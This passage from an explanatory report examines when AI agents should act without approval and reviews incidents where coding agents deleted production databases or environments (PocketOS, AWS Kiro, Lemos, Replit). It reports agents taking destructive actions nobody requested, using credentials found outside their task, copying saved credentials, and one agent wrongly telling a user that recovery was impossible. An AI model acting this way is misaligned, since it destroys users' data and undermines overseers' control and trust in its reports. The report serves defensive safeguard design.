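The difference fits the idea that agents are better at watching a system and choosing a known response than at writing something new for it, but the two groups of tasks probably also differ in length and difficulty. If most training runs stay healthy, an agent could do well at monitoring by correctly doing nothing, and might do much worse on real faults. OpenAI's figures cover research work, where a bad decision may waste expensive computing time but seldom interrupts a customer's payment.

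People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to an earlier OpenAI post cited in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### When an agent could roll back without asking

The main argument for letting an agent roll back a release without approval is that waiting can do more harm than a mistaken rollback. Suppose the online shop is losing 100 payments a minute, and the on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, read the agent's diagnosis and approve a rollback. The shop loses 1,500 payments during the wait. If the agent is right 70% of the time, acting immediately saves an average of 1,050 payments (0.7 × 1,500). The other 30% of the time, the agent rolls back a release that wasn't at fault. Acting immediately is still better on average unless each of these mistakes loses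 the shop more than 3,500 additional payments (1,050 ÷ 0.3).

An unnecessary rollback usually does far less harm than that. Customers lose a new feature for a few hours, and some connections may drop. The calculation also overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that the engineer would catch every mistake, and a tired person reading a plausible diagnosis will sometimes miss one.

But the agent may be right much less often when the failure is unusual. On SREGym's new kinds of problem, the best result for finding the cause was 51.3%. At 30% accuracy, waiting would be the better choice even if a mistake lost only about 640 payments. A rollback for the wrong reason can also delay the real repair, because engineers may spend time working out why it didn't help.

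The earlier version may also no longer work because the system has since changed, for example if a later release dropped a database column. Some failures continue even after their cause is gone. In one SREGym problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times, so a brief slowdown produces so many retries that the service stays overloaded. Clark and colleagues found that to end such a failure, the agent has to fix the fault that triggered it, remove the limit on computing resources that made the service vulnerable, and restart the programs to clear the traffic.

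A team can reduce these risks by checking that each action can be reversed before taking it. In the GuardedAct experiment, the model acting directly undid only 55% of the actions that failed their health check, while GuardedAct undid 90% because it had made this check. Asking a person in doubtful cases may also help. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) describes a system that sent about a third of its decisions to people. Compared with a language model acting alone, it roughly halved the study's measure of harm and resolved 78.6% of incidents instead of 72.4%, although the higher figure includes incidents that people resolved.

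A rollback is easier to authorise in advance than a newly written fix because the earlier version has already passed its tests and served real customers. For example, an engineer could approve a rule that lets the agent return a payment service to its previous version if failures double within a day of a release. The rule could exclude releases that changed the database, allow only one attempt, and page the engineer if payments didn't recover within five minutes. The agent could still misjudge the cause and roll back a release that wasn't at fault, but the engineer would already have accepted that risk.

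An engineer who approves a new fix in advance accepts whatever code the agent may later write during an outage, when there is the least time for tests and review. A new fix also requires a more exact diagnosis than a rollback. To roll back, the agent only has to identify the release that caused the failure, but to write a fix it has to understand the fault and avoid creating another.

A configuration change that restores a previous value is a rollback, and an engineer can authorise it on the same terms as other rollbacks. Choosing a new value is closer in risk to a new fix. In Incident-Arena, agents sometimes found the right setting but failed because they moved it past its permitted limit. The shop could let an agent restore any value that the service has recently used successfully, and require approval for a value it has never used.

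## Production data and systems deleted by agents

A mistaken rollback or restart is usually easy to reverse, but an agent with access to a live system may also be able to delete it. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, when he still didn't know whether he would get the data back. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the main events.

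### Nine seconds at PocketOS

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token, a long password that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
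4. It sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which the command identified only by a string of letters and numbers. The volume held the production database.
5. Railway's system deleted the volume at once, along with the backups attached to it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", although the system had handled the command like one from any script with a valid token.

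When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true. Crane does confirm that the agent's instructions included rules against destructive commands and, as at Bashi, the written rules didn't stop the agent.

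Cursor also advertises guardrails that can block commands capable of destroying a production system. Crane doesn't establish why they failed here. The command was an ordinary web request, and the instruction to delete appeared only in the text inside it, so a filter for well-known dangerous commands could easily have missed it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old, and spent the day helping customers rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Stripe was still billing some newer customers whose accounts didn't exist in the restored database.

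### What Railway recovered, and what had been missing

Railway later recovered all the data, and both companies had confirmed the recovery by April 30, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and these presumably made the recovery possible. The lasting harm was therefore much smaller than Crane first feared. Still, he didn't know about these backups, and Railway couldn't tell him for more than 30 hours whether it could recover anything, which is too long for a rental company with customers at the counter.

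Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be further limited to one environment. The agent had found an account-wide token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job needed.

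The narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. They limit where software can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that can change web addresses but not delete volumes. (Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that connect through a user's account.) If Crane's token had to manage the addresses of live services, a token limited to the production environment might still have let the agent delete the production database.

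A delay before permanent deletion would have been a more dependable safeguard, and Railway already had one on its website, where data from a deleted volume stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The older API that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since extended the delay to the API and to the deletion of backups.

### Kiro and the interruption at AWS

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer running it and gave it the same permissions. The engineers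 also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer more access than intended. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one region in mainland China, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro was involved, but it called this a coincidence because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting.

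The newspaper also described a second incident, involving another Amazon agent. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial is therefore about where the event happened and doesn't settle what the agent did.

Both "user error" and "agent error" contributed to the December interruption. A misconfigured role gave Kiro permission to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to delete it as a repair. Either narrower permissions or a more cautious repair would have prevented the interruption that day. The deletion at PocketOS also had two causes, a token with broad permissions and an agent's bad guess.

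Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to choose deletion over a smaller repair. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures comparing error rates with and without them. "User error" also poorly describes a policy of giving agents an engineer's full permissions, because that policy was the company's decision.

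### The approval rules that followed

AWS responded by training staff and requiring peer review for access to production. The review addresses both causes because a second engineer can question the access and the planned action.

Amazon's retail business had a series of outages in March 2026, with four serious incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. A senior vice president told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme that required engineers to document each change to about 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deploying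 it.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers didn't need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Both accounts can be true if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not engineers used AI.

Amazon says only one of the March incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so having a person make the decision did not prevent the outage.

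### When the test database is the live one

On July 13, 2026, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had emptied his production database. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Reportedly Deleted Software Engineer's Production Database During Local Testing*, he had asked it for sample data for tests on his own computer. The agent also ran the project's tests. Such tests often fill a database with invented records and erase them afterwards. The project's setting for the test database contained the address of the live one, so the cleanup emptied the live table of users and every table that depended on it.

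Lemos could have emptied the same tables himself by running the tests, but the agent ran them when he had asked only for data. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's explanation for "a handful" of other deletions, in which the model tried to redirect a temporary folder and wiped a user's home folder instead. That explanation doesn't account for what happened to Lemos's database. A few weeks later, the AI Incident Database recorded a similar case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5, a different company's model, wiped a production database by running a migration command meant for a disposable test database.

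The best-known early case dates from July 2025, when an agent from Replit, a service for building applications, deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The user, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data even though the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. Agents' reports on their own repairs were also unreliable in Incident-Arena, so backups are worth trying after a deletion whatever the agent says about them.

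Replit's chief executive wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. That weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. When a service does this, its customers don't have to remember to do it themselves. But in a project that manages its own settings, one wrong address can undo the separation, as Lemos's case showed a year later.

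### Which control would have prevented each loss

The table applies five controls to the four main cases. Its answers are judgements based on incomplete public accounts, particularly for AWS and Replit.

| Control | PocketOS | AWS | Lemos | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Yes, if the token could change only web addresses | Yes | Yes, with a login that worked only on a test database | Yes |
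| Separate environments | Yes, if the agent could find no production credentials | No, because the agent was working on the live system | Yes | Yes |
| Delayed deletion | Yes, it would have kept the data recoverable | Possibly | No | Depends on how the agent deleted the data |
| Backups out of reach | They limited the loss | No, because the harm was an interruption | They would have limited the loss | They limited the loss |
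| A person's approval | Perhaps | Probably | Unlikely | Perhaps |

Narrow credentials are the only control that would probably have prevented all four losses. But a team has to restrict every credential an agent can find, including those the team didn't deliberately provide. PocketOS, for example, never gave its agent the token for the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes similar behaviour inside OpenAI. When a job couldn't read its files, the model searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised this. Isolated environments and short-lived permissions, which Roblox uses, reduce this risk.

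Delayed deletion depends less on predicting what an agent will do. Abdelwahab states the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But like a veto window, a delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. That was easy at PocketOS, because the whole service failed, but would be harder for an archive that people open once a year. The delay also has to cover the command the agent uses. A host that waits 48 hours before deleting a volume wouldn't have helped Lemos, because a normal database command emptied the tables inside his volume without deleting the volume itself.

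Backups are protected from an agent only if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. Backups also have to be recent, so many databases can keep a continuous log of changes, which lets the owner restore the data to the minute before a deletion. The log needs the same protection as the backups.

### Why asking a person is weaker than it sounds

Human approval might have worked at AWS, where a second engineer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment, but it works less well when an agent asks often. Suppose the shop's agent asks permission for 200 commands a day, and one request in 10,000 would destroy something valuable. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. A dangerous request would arrive about once every 50 days, and by then the engineer would have learned from thousands of harmless ones to approve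 whatever the agent asks.

Some dangerous requests are also hard to recognise. The command at PocketOS named the volume by its identifier, which doesn't show whether the volume is in staging or production. If the agent had asked first, it would probably have said the volume was in staging, because it had assumed so. A careful engineer might still have asked why a credential problem required deleting anything. In Lemos's case, the agent might only have asked to run the tests, which most developers would approve without hesitation.

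A team could make human approval more effective by requiring it less often. Software could automatically allow commands that only read data, block any deletion in production that uses the agent's own login, and send only the remaining requests to a person. Each request should show facts that the software has looked up independently, such as "production database, last used four seconds ago", so that the engineer doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

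### Why code review would have come too late

The checks on pull requests would not have stopped any of these four agents, because the harm came from commands that took effect while the agents were still working. At PocketOS, there was no proposed change for a colleague to read or for RADAR or Vercel's classifier to score, and no new version for a canary release to compare with the old one.

In Lemos's project, a reviewer checking the configuration might have noticed the wrong database address long before the agent ran the tests, if the setting was in a file that went through review. Reviewing the agent's finished work would not have helped.

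### What incident collections can support

The cases here show that an agent can find a credential meant for something else or mistake a production system for a test one, and that both problems have occurred with more than one company's models. A team can use these cases as a checklist for its own systems.

Collections of incident reports can't show how often agents delete production data or systems, because nobody counts the actions that went well. Ten deletions in ten million agent tasks is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten in ten billion. A rising count doesn't prove that agents are getting more dangerous either. If incidents double while the use of agents triples, the rate has fallen by a third. The collections also leave out most deletions by people, so they can't show whether agents are worse than people.

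The number of incidents is uncertain. Crane's post drew millions of views, but a company that restores its data from a backup may never tell anyone. Incident records can also be wrong or out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, records "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two AWS outages, although Amazon disputes the second. The data-security company Cyera's collection of 188 cases also lacks a denominator, and Cyera benefits commercially if customers worry about losing data.

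OpenAI's system card comes closer to measuring a rate because it samples ordinary work instead of listing failures. OpenAI took coding sessions from its own staff, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them from the same points, and used a monitoring model to grade their actions. GPT-5.6 Sol more often than GPT-5.5 took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. In one real case, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others, which may have destroyed some unsaved work.

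OpenAI describes the overall rate of such actions as low. The category also includes behaviour other than deletion, such as disabling monitoring. OpenAI warns that its staff use the models differently from its customers. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In a separate test of whether agents overwrite a user's work, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so a company relying on that test alone would have had little warning of the change.

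Even a low rate of destructive errors can matter to a company that runs many agents. If an agent destroyed something important once in 100,000 tasks, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would expect a loss about every 100 days. The company could estimate its own rate by logging every deletion its agents attempt, including blocked ones, and checking how many a person had wanted.
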